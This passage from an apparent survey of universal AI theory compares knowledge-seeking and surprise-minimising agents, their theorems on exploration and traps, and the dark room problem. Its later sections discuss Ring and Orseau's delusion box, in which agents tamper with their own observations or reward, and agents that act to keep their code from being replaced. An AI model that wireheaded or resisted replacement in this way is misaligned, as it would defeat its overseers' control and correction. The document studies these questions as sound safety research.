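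Hirling and colleagues study a more general version with two biased coins, in which they discount each step by a factor γ and treat 1/(1 − γ) as the effective length of the task. They show that the gambler explores more when future rewards count for more. The same is true in the lever example. A log ξ agent that lives forever but discounts in this way pulls the lever with even odds if γ is greater than ½, or equivalently if the effective length is more than two steps.

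We therefore can't tell an agent's objective from the fact that it explores. KL-KSA, the log ξ agent and the prediction-seeking agent may all pull the lever at step 1, and so may an agent that is rewarded for silence. Surprise-minimising agents that learn by trial and error can also explore. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) report one that searches a maze for doors to a safe room, even though this brings more surprise early on. It needed an added exploration bonus to discover the route.

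### Levers that separate the agents

We can tell the agents apart by observing them with a different lever. The simplest change is to reverse what the lever does. The agent now starts in silence, and pulling the lever has probability ½ of starting coin flips that never stop. The possible observations after a pull have the same probabilities as before, so pulling at step 1 still yields 1 bit of information and an expected surprisal of 6 bits over ten steps. But leaving the lever alone now gives an expected surprisal of 0 bits instead of 10. KL-KSA pulls the lever and the log ξ agent doesn't, however long its lifetime.

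In another variant, the lever is connected to a lamp that works with probability ½. If the agent pulls the lever, it learns whether the lamp works but doesn't stop the coin flips. Pulling therefore adds 1 bit to the log ξ agent's expected surprisal without reducing it later.

The opposite change is to tell the agent that the original lever works. Pulling it then teaches KL-KSA nothing, so KL-KSA has no reason to pull it. The log ξ agent does have a reason, because pulling the lever lets it avoid all 10 bits of noise.

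| Lever, over ten steps | Information gain | Surprisal if pulled at step 1 | Surprisal if never pulled | KL-KSA | log ξ agent | Shannon-KSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May stop the flips | 1 | 6 | 10 | Pulls at some step | Pulls at step 1 | Pulls at step 10 |
| May start the flips | 1 | 6 | 0 | Pulls at some step | Never pulls | Pulls at step 1 |
| May light a lamp | 1 | 11 | 10 | Pulls at some step | Never pulls | Pulls at some step |
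| Certain to stop the flips | 0 | 0 | 10 | Indifferent | Pulls at step 1 | Never pulls |

Only KL-KSA has a reason to pull the lever that may start the flips, because doing so offers knowledge but risks noise. When the lever is certain to stop the flips, pulling it brings quiet and no knowledge, so only the log ξ agent has a reason to act. *Information is Power* (Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes a comparable test for learned agents, with an empty room and a room of moving particles that the agent could stop. The surprise minimiser often hid in the empty room, while an agent rewarded for information about the state of the rooms found the particles and watched them without stopping them.

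## What has been proved

In the coin and lever examples, each agent starts with only a handful of candidates. The theorems below cover agents that start with infinitely many, up to and including every computable environment, and most of them concern the long run. They assume that the true environment, written μ (mu), is in the agent's class and has a prior weight w(μ) above zero. Most of the arguments use one inequality, which Leike and Hutter call dominance:

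ξ(h) ≥ w(μ) · μ(h).

Here ξ(h) and μ(h) are the probabilities that the mixture and the true environment give to all the observations in a history h, given the actions. The inequality holds because ξ(h) is a sum of non-negative terms w(ν) · ν(h), one of which is w(μ) · μ(h).

### Entropy seekers in deterministic worlds

Orseau proved that his first knowledge-seeking agent is strongly asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions, which set how far ahead the agent looks. Leike and Hutter give the result for both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA in the class of all deterministic computable environments. Strong asymptotic optimality means that the value of the agent's policy converges, with probability 1, to the highest value any policy could reach. Weak asymptotic optimality only requires the shortfall to vanish on average over time.

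The reason is easiest to see for a Shannon-KSA that has finitely many possible observations, plans m steps at a time and finishes each plan before making the next. In a deterministic world μ(h) is always 1, so ξ(h) never falls below w(μ), and the agent's total lifetime surprisal is at most −log₂ w(μ). Because this total is finite, the surprisal of what happens during each plan tends to zero. The probability that the mixture gives to those observations therefore tends to 1, and the entropy that the agent expects from its best plan tends to zero.

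Suppose that some other plan would bring at least ε bits of surprisal in the true environment μ, where ε is any fixed positive number. In a deterministic world, no observation can lower the weight of μ, so it never falls below w(μ), and the agent values this other plan at w(μ) · ε or more. Its best plan must be worth at least as much. But the value of the best plan tends to zero, so from some point on every plan for the next m steps would bring less than ε bits of surprisal. The agent reaches the optimum because the optimum itself tends to zero.

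Some condition on the horizon is necessary. An agent that looks ten steps ahead, weighs all ten equally and makes a new plan at every step could put off the same experiment forever, because doing it at the end of the window is always worth as much as doing it now.

Asymptotic optimality is harder to achieve for agents that seek reward than for those that seek knowledge. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, proved that no agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal for reward, and that a weakly optimal one exists for some ways of discounting. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, limits the negative result to deterministic agents, because a later agent called Inq avoids it by acting partly at random. If a deterministic agent stops experimenting, it may miss a change in an action it no longer uses. If it keeps experimenting,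 it may lose reward each time and so repeatedly fall short of the optimum. A knowledge seeker avoids this problem because it gains utility from its experiments.

### How noise and missing probability mislead them

In a stochastic environment, dominance gives a weaker bound on surprisal:

−log₂ ξ(h) ≤ −log₂ w(μ) − log₂ μ(h).

The last term is zero in a deterministic world, but with noise it can grow without limit. The agent may then never stop being surprised, so the argument above fails.

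Suppose that at each step an agent can watch either the tosses of two coins it knows to be fair or a constant bit whose value it doesn't know. The coins yield 2 bits of surprisal at every step, whereas the constant bit yields 1 bit the first time the agent looks and none afterwards. Shannon-KSA never looks at the constant bit, however far ahead it plans. After a million steps it still gives each value a probability of ½, although a single look would have revealed the value. Square-KSA makes the same choice.

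Shannon-KSA can also prefer an uninformative action if its mixture is a semimeasure, meaning that the probabilities can add up to less than 1. This happens in Leike and Hutter's example, described earlier. The agent values the uninformative action at −0.5 · log₂ 0.5 entirely because of uncertainty about whether the environment will end, even though all the candidate environments assign the same probability to that.

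KL-KSA would correctly choose the informative action here even without rescaling, because it assigns that action a value of 0.1 · log₂ (0.1 / 0.05) = 0.1 bits and the uninformative action a value of zero.

Rescaling the mixture by Solomonoff's method, the remedy given earlier, preserves dominance because it gives every history at least as much probability as before. Leike and Hutter show that discarding every program that stops is a worse remedy, because for some universal machines no program can approximate the resulting mixture, even in the limit.

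### How much there is to learn

The information an agent can expect to gain over its whole life is at most the entropy of its prior, because the entropy of its final beliefs can't be negative. If the prior has 10 bits of entropy, the agent can expect at most 100 steps with an expected gain of 0.1 bits or more.

This limit is infinite for Solomonoff's prior, the prior that matters most to the theory. A simpler prior gives the nth candidate in a list a weight proportional to 1/(n · (log n)²), starting from n = 2. These weights have a finite sum, but their entropy is infinite, because each term of the entropy is roughly 1/(n · log n) and the sum of those terms grows without bound. Solomonoff's prior gives every candidate at least some constant fraction of the weight that any given computable prior gives it, including this one. Apart from a few large weights, a larger weight contributes more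 to the entropy, so the entropy of Solomonoff's prior is also infinite.

This doesn't mean that the agent will learn forever at a steady rate. If μ is the true environment, the expected total divergence between μ's predictions and the mixture's is at most −log₂ w(μ). The entropy of the prior is the prior-weighted average of these bounds over all the candidates, and it can be infinite even though each bound is finite.

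Planning is difficult for an agent that lives forever and counts every step equally, because many plans may have infinite value, and then the agent can't rank them. Leike and Hutter avoid the problem by giving the agent a finite lifetime. A steeper prior, with weights proportional to 2 to the power −2K(ν), also works because its entropy is finite. Ordinary discounting works too when the number of possible observations is fixed at N, because each step then brings at most log₂ N bits and the discounted sum stays finite.

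Sun and colleagues show that discounting can fail without such a limit. In their example, the agent faces a growing collection of slot machines, where machine n has n possible outcomes and its first pull brings an expected gain of about log n. The collection grows so fast that the best gain available at step t is about e^(t²). This grows faster than any discount factor can shrink it, so the value of the agent's plans is infinite. They conclude that the information in the environment, or the speed at which it grows, must be limited.

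### What KL-KSA learns about the road not taken

Orseau and colleagues designed KL-KSA for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior over it. Their main result is that the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, whereas AIXI has no such guarantee.

The argument resembles the one for Shannon-KSA. Take an agent with the same m-step plans and a prior of finite entropy:

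1. Under the mixture, the expected gains from all its plans add up to at most Ent(w).
2. By dominance, the mixture gives each history at least w(μ) times its true probability. In the true environment, the expected gains therefore add up on average to at most Ent(w) / w(μ). This is finite, so the gain that the agent expects from its best plan shrinks to zero with probability 1.
3. Suppose that μ and ξ still make different predictions about some other plan, with a divergence of at least ε. The agent values that plan at ε or more, multiplied by the current weight of μ.
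4. An unlucky run of observations can lower the weight of μ, but with probability 1 it doesn't approach zero. The weight equals w(μ) · μ(h) / ξ(h). In the true environment, the average next value of ξ(h) / μ(h) never exceeds its present value, and a positive quantity with this property settles at a finite limit.
5. The value of the other plan can therefore tend to zero only if the divergence does. In the long run the mixture predicts correctly what would follow any m-step plan, including all the plans that the agent rejects.

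If the prior has infinite entropy, the sum in the first step may be infinite. But the rest of the argument requires only that the gain from each plan tend to zero. This still happens if there are finitely many possible observations, because the candidates that keep their weight come to agree about the results of what the agent actually does.

In the example where AIXI never noticed that an unused action had begun to bring the maximum reward, KL-KSA would eventually predict what that action brings, provided the change shows within m steps. KL-KSA always gives some weight to environments in which the action has changed, so testing the action always has some expected gain.

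This is still less than full knowledge of the environment, because a candidate that matches μ for another million steps and then differs from it will remain credible. The predictions also start from the agent's present situation, so KL-KSA may never learn what was behind a door that has closed for good.

Orseau and colleagues also show that KL-KSA doesn't count noise as information. This follows directly from the split of expected surprisal into separate terms for noise and information gain.

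### Traps

The third result is that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. The learning result alone wouldn't ensure this. An agent stuck forever in an empty room predicts the outcome of every available action perfectly, so it satisfies that result. But a KL-KSA that foresees the empty room expects to learn nothing there, so it values the room at zero.

How a KL-KSA treats a possible trap depends on what else it could learn. Suppose a door leads to an inescapable trap with probability 0.1 and is otherwise harmless, and the agent could learn 20 bits elsewhere. Opening the door shows the agent which kind of door it is, which gives it 0.469 bits in expectation. The agent expects 0.469 + 0.9 · 20 = 18.47 bits in total if it opens the door first, 20 if it never opens it, and 20.469 if it has time to learn everything else before opening it. A patient KL-KSA therefore opens the door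 last. If it had to choose between opening the door now and never opening it, it would open it once less than about 4.7 bits remained elsewhere, because the expected loss, a tenth of those bits, would then be less than 0.469 bits.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) shows that, under a further assumption, any reward-seeking agent guaranteed to become asymptotically optimal in every stochastically computable environment is eventually destroyed or incapacitated. Such an agent must keep trying actions that look bad, in case one of them has become the best, and some of those actions may be fatal. KL-KSA has no guarantee about reward and can leave a dangerous action alone for as long as it learns more from other sources.

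### Why the agent has to plan

All these arguments assume that the agent compares whole plans. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed lifetime maximises its expected total information gain by doing this, following the planning equation with information gain as its utility.

An agent that always takes the action with the largest immediate gain can learn much less than one that plans ahead. Suppose the agent stands beside a coin that lands on one side 90% of the time, but it doesn't know which side. An archive of eight unknown constant bits is two steps away. Walking teaches the agent nothing, whereas another toss always has some expected gain. The greedy agent therefore stays with the coin forever and learns at most 1 bit, while an agent that plans ten steps ahead walks to the archive and learns 8 bits.

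Sun and colleagues' exact planning algorithm has to consider every sequence of actions and observations, so the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of steps it looks ahead. With two actions and two observations, looking twenty steps ahead means considering about a trillion sequences.

### A long-run bound for surprise minimisers

The theorems so far are about knowledge seekers. The bound in this subsection is derived from dominance, a standard tool in the theory of Bayesian prediction. It is not a published theorem about surprise-minimising agents.

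Take the logarithm of both sides of the dominance inequality, reverse the signs and average over the histories that a policy π would produce in the true environment. This gives

expected surprisal ≤ Ent(μ, π) − log₂ w(μ),

where Ent(μ, π) is the entropy of all the observations that π would produce in μ. The expected surprisal also can't be less than Ent(μ, π), because the difference between them is a KL divergence. So the true environment's own noise accounts for all but −log₂ w(μ) bits of the total, however long the agent lives and whatever policy it follows.

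A deterministic world has no noise, so the total surprisal is finite. Under Solomonoff's prior, an environment with a 100-bit program can cause at most about 100 bits of surprisal, or an average of 0.0001 bits per step over a million steps. The same limit applies to an agent that acts at random. If the score is surprisal, every agent is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in deterministic worlds, so this property is no evidence that the log ξ agent chooses well.

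In a noisy world, the choice of policy matters more as time passes. If one policy produces 0.1 bits less noise per step than another, it will have produced 100 bits less after 1,000 steps. That is the most extra surprise the agent could ever expect from not knowing an environment with a 100-bit program. Beyond that point, the less noisy policy has the lower expected total surprise, whatever the agent had to learn to follow it.

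The same reasoning applies when the agent chooses by its own beliefs, as it must. If the prior has finite entropy, the expected information from two plans can differ by at most that entropy. If their expected noise differs by more than that, noise alone determines which plan the log ξ agent prefers. A prior with infinite entropy gives no such fixed limit, but the expected information per step still tends to zero under any given policy, while the expected noise per step need not.

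The bound doesn't ensure that the agent finds the least surprising policy. Suppose it watches a coin that it knows lands heads 90% of the time, which gives an expected surprise of 0.469 bits per step. It could instead go through a one-way door, which it believes leads to silence with probability 0.01 and otherwise to a fair coin forever. Over m steps it expects 0.469 · m bits if it stays and about 0.08 + 0.99 · m bits if it goes, so it stays, no matter how long it expects to live. If the door leads to silence, the agent never finds out, and it continues to average 0.469 bits per step when it could have averaged almost none. The good enough effect leaves AIXI short of the best reward in much the same way. KL-KSA would go through the door, since it has nothing to learn from the known coin.

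### Computation, priors and speed

No program can compute what these agents do, but Leike and Hutter measure how far from computable they are. A quantity is limit-computable if some program can print a series of guesses that converges to the right answer, even if the program never indicates how close its latest guess is. Leike and Hutter regard limit-computability as the minimum standard an ideal model must meet to be of any use in practice.

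For finite lifetimes, Leike and Hutter prove that both Shannon-KSA and KL-KSA have limit-computable policies whose value is within any chosen ε of the optimum. A program can approximate the mixture, and from it the value of each plan, well enough to find a nearly best action after enough time. Exactly optimal policies are harder to compute, because two actions may have values so close that no approximation ever shows which is better. Leike and Hutter place these policies one level higher, where a program making successive guesses would also need an oracle for the halting problem (whether a given program ever stops). They expect that this can't be improved but leave the question open. Their argument requires only that the optimal value be limit-computable. The log ξ agent's optimal value is too, so the result extends to that agent.

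Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp follows a knowledge-seeking policy whenever it could gain more than a threshold amount of information, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected reward. The threshold falls over time, but slowly enough that the share of steps spent exploring approaches zero. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version of the agent.

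Every computable surprise minimiser loses the finite bound in at least one computable, deterministic world. This follows from a sequence that Leike and Hutter use to prove that Solomonoff's prior is not computable. The sequence always continues with whichever bit the predictor considers less likely, or with either one if they are equally likely. If the predictor is computable, so is the sequence, and it causes at least 1 bit of surprisal at every step.

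The choice of prior affects these results through w(μ), the weight the agent gives to the true environment. The theorems hold for any positive weight, but a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ raises the limit on a surprise minimiser's extra surprisal to 1,000 bits. A knowledge seeker with such a small weight can also ignore a revealing experiment for a very long time, because the value it places on the experiment depends partly on that weight.

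The guarantees also provide very little information about speed. With 1,024 equally credible deterministic candidates, the argument used above for KL-KSA shows only that the agent makes at most 10 · 1,024², or about 10 million, plans while some alternative would still bring at least 1 bit of surprisal. If the world allows experiments that each rule out half of the remaining candidates, ten experiments are enough to leave only one candidate.

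Sun and colleagues prove a rate under much stronger assumptions. Their environment has a finite number S of states, and the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. After n trials of an action in a state, the expected information gain from one more trial is less than (S − 1)/(2n) in natural-logarithm units. With ten states and 1,000 trials, that is about 0.0065 bits. They also replace the exponential search with a calculation that treats the agent's present beliefs as fixed and needs much less computation. They show that its result approaches the exact answer if the agent can get from every state to every other. None of these assumptions holds for the class of all computable environments.

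## Thought experiments about self-deception and traps

The theorems cover very large classes of environments, but they don't describe how an agent behaves in any particular one. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau compare a prediction seeker and a knowledge seeker, first in environments where the agent can tamper with its own observations, then in environments that can also tamper with the agent. Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and support them with "arguments" instead of proofs, so the steps need checking.

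### The delusion box

A delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and the box. Each action then consists of an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and a program, which the box runs on whatever the inner environment sends back. The agent sees only the program's output. The box represents real shortcuts, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers a robot's reward.

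Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be nearly sure that the box exists. A reward seeker then programs the box to report the maximum reward, and a goal seeker programs it to produce the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the agent's goal.

The prediction seeker programs the box to produce a predictable stream, such as endless zeros. Ring and Orseau argue this by counting prediction errors. In a deterministic world, the agent makes about −log₂ w errors while it learns an environment with prior weight w. All the environments that contain a box have more weight together than the true one has alone, so the agent discovers the box before it can predict the inner environment behind it. If these weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent needs about 10 errors to become convinced that the box exists and about 1,000 to learn the inner environment. By switching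 to zeros it avoids most of the remaining 990, but it can no longer see the inner environment, whereas the reward seeker can overwrite its reward and still see everything else.

In a deterministic world, the box prevents only a finite number of errors. If the agent already predicts the inner environment perfectly, zeros are no improvement. With noise, the box can prevent errors without limit, because an agent that watches a fair coin mispredicts half the flips forever. The log ξ agent uses the box for the same reason it uses the lever that is certain to stop the flips.

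The knowledge seeker tries to rule out candidate environments. Suppose 1,024 equally credible candidates remain, all with a working box. If the agent programs the box to show zeros, every candidate predicts zeros, so the agent rules out none. If it looks at the inner environment instead, ten experiments that each rule out half the remaining candidates will leave only one. The box shows the agent only what the agent programmed, so Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge seeker will not use it consistently.

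Their argument covers only the version of the agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. The argument also has a gap because their knowledge seeker counts only what it will know m steps ahead. Like the earlier agent that weighs every step in its window equally, it can therefore put off an experiment forever. If its fixed tie-breaking rule favours the box, it observes zeros the whole time.

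### A box that produces random bits

Ring and Orseau's knowledge seeker is the whole-history Square-KSA, an entropy seeker for deterministic worlds. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard notes that their result requires the box's programs to be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability. A box with access to random bits violates this condition.

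The machine with the red and green lights can serve as the inner environment. The agent is again 90% sure that the machine works, and it can run any of these programs on the light:

| Program in the box | Expected surprisal | Noise | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the light alone | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Swap red and green | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Half the time, show a random colour instead | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.04 |
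| Always show a random colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always show green | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shannon-KSA and Square-KSA choose the random colours. An observation with two possible values can have at most 1 bit of expected surprisal, so nothing in the inner environment could give them a reason to switch. The prediction seeker and the log ξ agent choose constant green. KL-KSA either leaves the light alone or swaps the colours, and is indifferent between the two because it can reverse a known swap.

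In Luke Muehlhauser's 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, Orseau acknowledged that his 2011 agent, the entropy seeker, works only in deterministic environments and might stare at a detuned television forever, which one could well consider self-delusion. The television is part of the inner environment, so this agent can get stuck even without a delusion box.

KL-KSA escapes the random box only if some of its candidates are random. If every candidate is a deterministic program, the noise term is zero, and even KL-KSA treats each random bit as information about which program is its environment. With random candidates in its class, it can learn that the box produces coin flips and then stop seeking them out. This may take a while if the agent is unsure whether the flips are fair, but in that case it is still learning something real about the box. Orseau expected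 KL-KSA to behave better in deterministic worlds too, by occasionally exploring elsewhere instead of staying with one source of information for too long.

### Can an agent fake knowledge?

In the same interview, Orseau argued that an agent can give itself reward by manipulating its environment, but it can't give itself new knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put there.

The data processing inequality, a standard theorem, makes this precise. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) cites it to show that modifying a signal can never make it more informative. The box's output depends on the inner environment only through the original observation, so it can't contain more information about that environment than the observation did. This is why no program in the table exceeds 0.21 bits.

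The same fact makes predictability easy to fake, because an agent that writes its own observations knows what they will be, so their surprisal is zero. Neither result depends on how well the agent learns or plans.

Orseau's claim requires the agent to remember what it has done. He and Ring also studied environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, and he told Muehlhauser that the agent would generally find such changes hard to notice. Suppose an agent reads a constant bit ten times, forgetting it after each reading. Its beliefs change by 1 bit each time, or 10 bits in total, but it never knows more than 1 bit. An agent that earned utility for every change in its stored beliefs would therefore have a reason to forget. An agent that follows the planning equation has no reason to plan this, because its imagined future includes the whole history, in which the later readings add nothing to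 the first.

### When the environment can rewrite the agent

In the second stage of the thought experiment, the agent's code is part of the inner environment, and the environment can read and change it. A separate, infinitely fast computer runs the code. At each step, the agent proposes its next version, and the environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run. An agent can therefore lose the ability to pursue its utility, which Ring and Orseau call mortality.

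For comparison, they define a survival agent, which gets utility 1 at every step when it has its original code. Like AIXI, this agent can stop exploring too soon, because it may never retry an action that once led the environment to delete its code for a step.

The prediction seeker comes to resemble the survival agent. Ring and Orseau consider a case in which the environment can replace the agent's code with a "simpleton" that makes the box pass on the inner environment's observations unchanged. As long as the original code runs, the agent can keep predicting correctly indefinitely. If the code were replaced, it would face the full complexity of the inner environment and make many errors. Its best plan is therefore to stay in the box and keep its code intact.

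But an agent in the box can't see threats coming. To live longer it must look at the inner environment, and looking causes prediction errors. Suppose the agent has 100 steps left and sees only what look like coin flips in the inner environment. With probability p, something will replace its code after step 10, unless the agent watches the inner environment for those ten steps and learns how to avoid it. If the agent stays blind, it expects 100 − 45p correct predictions. If it watches first, it expects 5 + 90 = 95, so it watches only if p is greater than 1/9. A survival agent would watch however small the threat, because watching doesn't lower its utility. Ring and Orseau suspect that the prediction seeker will often find the box more appealing.

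How much the prediction seeker values its survival depends on what would replace it. For the reward seeker, Ring and Orseau use a different simpleton, which makes the box output zeros forever. A prediction seeker would lose nothing by being replaced with this simpleton, because the zeros would be as predictable as the zeros it programs itself.

The knowledge seeker also tries to keep its code intact, because it needs to choose its experiments intelligently. To show that it is still not a survival agent, Ring and Orseau use a stand-in that gets utility 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that an agent with altered code receives only predictable input, so any surprise implies that the code is intact. But an agent can keep its code intact and still get no utility, for example by hiding in a safe, empty room. The knowledge seeker therefore has reasons to take risks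 that a survival agent would refuse. Once KL-KSA has learned everything else it can, it opens the door that may lead to a trap, whereas a survival agent with no need to open the door would leave it shut.

This argument also depends on what the replacement code does. If the new code pointed the agent's sensors at a fair coin, the stand-in would keep being surprised after losing its own code. KL-KSA would gain nothing from the coin once it knew the coin was fair, but it could accept a replacement that explored as well as it did.

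Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) formally defined death for agents like AIXI. When the probabilities that a mixture assigns to the possible next observations add up to less than 1, they interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it will die. On this interpretation, rescaling the mixture, which fixed Shannon-KSA's choice earlier, also makes the agent certain that it will survive.

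Without rescaling, the missing probability adds nothing to a plan's value, so death counts as zero utility from then on. Whether an agent prefers to die then depends on the sign of its expected utility. Ten coin flips are worth −10 to the log ξ agent, so it would prefer to die at once. The prediction seeker expects 5 correct predictions from the same flips and would prefer to live. Adding 1 to the log ξ agent's utility at every step would change none of its choices if its lifetime were fixed, but it would make ten flips as good as death and ten blank signals better than death. Square-KSA's utility is also negative, so under the formula that Ring and Orseau use, it would prefer death here too. This doesn't affect their conclusion that the knowledge seeker tries to survive, because in their model the observations continue after the agent loses its code. For KL-KSA, the expected utility of continuing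 to live is never below zero, so death is never the better option.

### A trap where nothing varies

Orseau warned Muehlhauser that defining the pursuit of knowledge as learning to predict every possible future may lead the agent to jump into a trap where its observations are the same whatever it does. The agent would then predict perfectly, which Orseau thought could also be called a kind of self-delusion.

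Suppose there are again 1,024 equally credible candidates. The agent can run ten experiments that will identify the true one, or it can jump into a pit where every action leads to darkness. All the candidates predict the same darkness in the pit, so an agent that wants accurate predictions about its remaining future can get them in one step by jumping, instead of ten by experimenting. But after the jump it still has 1,024 candidates and no way to tell which is true.

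KL-KSA and the log ξ agent both value the pit at zero. KL-KSA does so because it has nothing to learn there, as in any other such trap. Zero is the lowest expected value it can assign to any plan, so it prefers the experiments. For the log ξ agent, zero is the highest expected value a plan can have. The pit works like a delusion box that the agent can't turn off. Critics of active inference raise a similar objection, the dark room problem.

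### Utilities defined on a model of the world

Hibbard wanted to prevent self-delusion without requiring an agent to seek knowledge. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he objects that knowledge seekers have very specialised utilities and may still pursue their goal through harmful steps, such as gathering resources or protecting themselves. He had already proposed an alternative in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). The agent infers a model of its environment from its history. It then uses the model to estimate the state of the world, including parts it can't observe, and its utility depends on that state instead of on its observations.

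His example is a small world with three switches that follow a regular cycle, except that at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent has sensors for two of the switches and gets utility when its action matches the third. It can also override both sensors with values it chooses, which gives it a delusion box.

The third switch always takes the value that one of the visible switches had a step earlier, so an agent that leaves its sensors alone always knows the right action. If the agent overrides them, it can still be certain at the first step, but it is only 99% sure at each of the next two and less sure after that. The fake readings don't move the third switch, so they can't increase the agent's utility. The agent has to learn this model before using it, and Hibbard suggests that Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility could guide it during this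 training.

In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) admits that his solution needs an accurate model, but argues that an agent with a bad model will fail in simpler ways first. For example, he might shoot himself while drying his hair if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

Everitt and Hutter give a simple formal version of Hibbard's argument. They split the state of the world into an inner state and the setting of the box. If utility depends only on the inner state, the box's setting doesn't affect expected utility, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. But they show that a utility defined on the state of the world can still favour self-delusion. If utility equals the reward that comes out of the box, which is also a fact about the world, the agent maximises it by setting the box to report 1.

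Orseau also suggested to Muehlhauser that knowledge seeking might be the only non-trivial utility that an agent can't fake, though he said he wasn't completely sure. These results count against that suggestion, because an agent can't fake a utility that depends only on the inner state either.

Hibbard's method could keep even a prediction seeker out of the delusion box. Suppose the agent gets utility for correctly predicting what the inner environment sends, whether or not the box lets it through. If the inner environment sends the same unknown bit for ten steps, an agent that observes it expects 9.5 correct predictions, while one that uses the box to see only zeros expects 5. The modified agent would therefore choose to observe the inner environment. It would still prefer predictable surroundings to noisy ones, and would still jump into the pit if that made the inner environment unchanging.

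The designer of such an agent has to specify which part of its model represents the inner environment. Everitt and Hutter point out that it may be very hard to specify a utility on an agent's internal state if the designers can't interpret that state, as with a neural network. KL-KSA doesn't need this distinction, because it values information about the box and about the world behind it equally.

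## Whether minimising surprise already produces curiosity

The log ξ agent seeks information only if it expects the learning to prevent more surprise than it adds. Proponents of active inference, the theory of perception and action that Karl Friston and others developed in neuroscience, hold that an agent that minimises surprise over the long run will seek information as a matter of course. The disagreement is mostly verbal, because active inference measures surprise against what an agent prefers, and its planning formula has a separate term for information gain.

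### The free energy principle

Active inference rests on the free energy principle, which holds that living things persist by keeping the surprisal of their sensations low. An organism usually can't calculate that surprisal, because it would have to average over everything that might have caused the sensation. It can calculate an upper bound, the variational free energy:

free energy = surprisal + KL(the agent's beliefs ‖ exact Bayesian beliefs).

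The agent can work out this sum without knowing either part. For example, the agent that is 90% sure its machine works sees a red light, which has a surprisal of 2.47 bits. Exact updating would leave the agent undecided about whether the machine works. If it keeps its old belief instead, the divergence adds 0.53 bits and the free energy is about 3 bits. Better perception can only lower the free energy to 2.47 bits. To lower it further, the agent must act so that its next observations are less surprising.

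### Why organisms leave dark rooms

The dark room problem is that if organisms avoid surprise, they should apparently find a dark, silent room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss it in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, which is written as a conversation between an information theorist (Thornton), a physicist (Friston) and a philosopher (Clark).

Thornton presents a dilemma for the claim that agents reduce surprise. If an agent can interpret its sensations in any way, the claim fits every possible behaviour. If it cannot interpret them, and probabilities are just the frequencies of raw sensations, the agent should go to the nearest dark room.

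Friston replies that a dark room minimises H(s), the entropy of the agent's sensations, but not necessarily H(s|m), their average surprisal under the agent's model m. The model includes expectations that evolution has built into the body and brain, so a dark room has low surprisal only for a creature that evolved to live in one, as some cave animals did. A creature that expects a rich environment finds the room surprising and leaves.

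A surprise-minimising agent's expectations can keep it out of a dark room only if they resist learning. The average surprisal under a model is the entropy of the sensations plus the KL divergence between their actual frequencies and the model's probabilities. In a dark room the entropy is zero, so all the surprise comes from the divergence, which a learning agent removes by staying until its model predicts the darkness.

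Suppose an agent gives darkness a probability of 0.01, as if it had seen 99 lit moments and one dark one, and updates these counts after each moment. The first dark moment has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. After 100 dark moments the next one has 0.99 bits, and after 10,000 it has 0.014. If the probability is instead fixed at 0.01, every dark moment has a surprisal of 6.64 bits. Friston illustrates the same point with someone who arrives for a football match, finds the ground empty, and is surprised until they find an explanation or a new model.

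A universal agent wouldn't even need the 10,000 moments. Its predictions take its actions into account, so if it knows that a door leads to a dark room, it expects darkness when it walks through. It would be surprised there only if it based its expectations on how often creatures of its kind are in dark rooms.

The expectations in Friston's reply are therefore preferences. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives the same reply, with aversion to dehydration and to low blood sugar as examples of innate prior beliefs. Hunger, like cold in the earlier example, must stay "surprising" for the theory to explain why an animal looks for food.

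Thornton's other worry, that the principle fits anything, also has some merit. He imagines camera robots that all minimise surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot does nothing because it finds blobs unsurprising. Another expects textured images, so it moves away and settles in front of a tartan flag. A third recognises a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Friston answers that selection would favour the robot with the lowest average free energy in its environment, and Clark objects that someone must first specify the environment and the job. Friston accepts that "minimise surprise" alone is a tautology, like "survival of the fittest", and says the explanation lies in how organisms do it.

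### A room with food in it

*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room problem as several related concerns: whether the theory has empirical content, whether it can predict which surroundings an organism will seek, and whether it explains exploration. Built-in preferences help to specify the surroundings but don't explain exploration.

Sun and Firestone (2020) revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem*, arguing that an agent can "hack" the goal of minimising prediction error by moving somewhere predictable where nothing happens. The agent might leave again to explore, since learning now can prevent errors later. But Sun and Firestone point out that people also dance, read poetry and ride rollercoasters, and sometimes enter unpredictable situations for the thrill of it. Exploring to reduce later errors doesn't explain those cases.

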